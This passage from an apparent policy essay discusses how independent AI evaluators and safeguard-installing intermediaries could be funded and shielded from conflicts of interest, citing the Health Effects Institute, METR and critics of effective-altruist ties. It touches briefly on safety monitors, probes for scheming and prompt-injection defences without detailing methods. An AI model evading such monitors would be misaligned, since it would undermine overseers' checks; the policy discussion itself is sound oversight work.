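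Pooled funding directly addresses concerns about who pays for such a body. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency and carmakers set up the Health Effects Institute to study the effects of vehicle emissions, and each side pays about half of the institute's core costs. Industry groups later disputed two studies that had linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. Carmakers kept funding the institute, even though this wasn't the result the industry had hoped for.

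A similar fund for an AI intermediary could be small. A team of seven engineers might cost roughly $4.2 million a year. If governments or donors paid half and six developers split the rest equally, each developer would pay about $350,000 a year, not much more than the salary of one research engineer. The developers would have to commit for all five years, so that none could stop paying because it disliked a result. They wouldn't have to promise to adopt anything, which would also reduce the risk under competition law.

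Pooled funding protects an intermediary from one angry company but not from all of them together. If every developer disliked a method because it slowed models down, they could let the fund lapse after five years. The public money is therefore important, and outsiders should choose which methods the team works on.

The most practical arrangement is probably to pool funding and bar anyone from assessing a method they helped to install. Existing nonprofits could then help in some cases and assess in others, without the need for new organisations. For example, Redwood could help OpenAI with a monitor, and Transluce could later test it. The two would need to disclose any shared staff, donors or board members, since these ties might make Transluce reluctant to criticise Redwood's work.

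### Attacks on the evaluators

Evaluators can follow all these rules and still face political attacks. Critics have singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and its donors have funded much of the research on AI safety. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies.

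One criticism of the Hugging Face investigation is that a lead outside investigator is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and METR has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. This answers the criticism well for the finished investigation, but METR has agreed to do more work at OpenAI. METR could keep that investigator out of assessments of OpenAI, as Apollo does with people who have a financial interest.

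Critics also point out that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. They are right about the skills, because nearly all the engineers who know how to run a safeguard on live traffic have worked for a developer. An intermediary that refused to hire them would struggle to do its job. A waiting period before new hires work on their former employer's models would be more sensible than a ban.

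In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the broader ties between AI companies, funders and evaluators. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. For example, Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked at Longview Philanthropy, an effective altruist funder. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies had such links to the groups that judged them. The test in METR's own conflict policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less, and Bak-Coleman suggests that many would.

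The links are real, and evaluators should disclose them more fully than AEF-1 requires. But we can't tell from them which way the evaluators would lean. Donors with shares in AI companies may prefer reassuring reports, while donors who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe may prefer alarming ones. Bak-Coleman, who dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims", worries that evaluators are too close to the industry to oversee it. Other critics of effective altruism complain that the movement exaggerates AI's dangers. An evaluator can't satisfy both Bak-Coleman and these critics by becoming tougher or gentler with companies.

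Evaluators can still widen the range of people involved. People well outside effective altruism signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for scepticism about predictions of AI catastrophe, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is best known for research on bias in face recognition. They endorsed the letter's conditions, not any particular evaluator, but their signatures suggest that people who disagree about AI's biggest risks can agree on how outsiders should check them.

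An intermediary that only installed methods would be less exposed to political attack, because it wouldn't announce that a company was dangerous. Anyone with access could also rerun its tests to check whether a probe worked. Its choice of problems could still look partisan, especially if it began with scheming, which sceptics often consider speculative. It could instead start with defences against prompt injection, which banks and government agencies already want, and recruit some of its engineers and donors from ordinary computer security.
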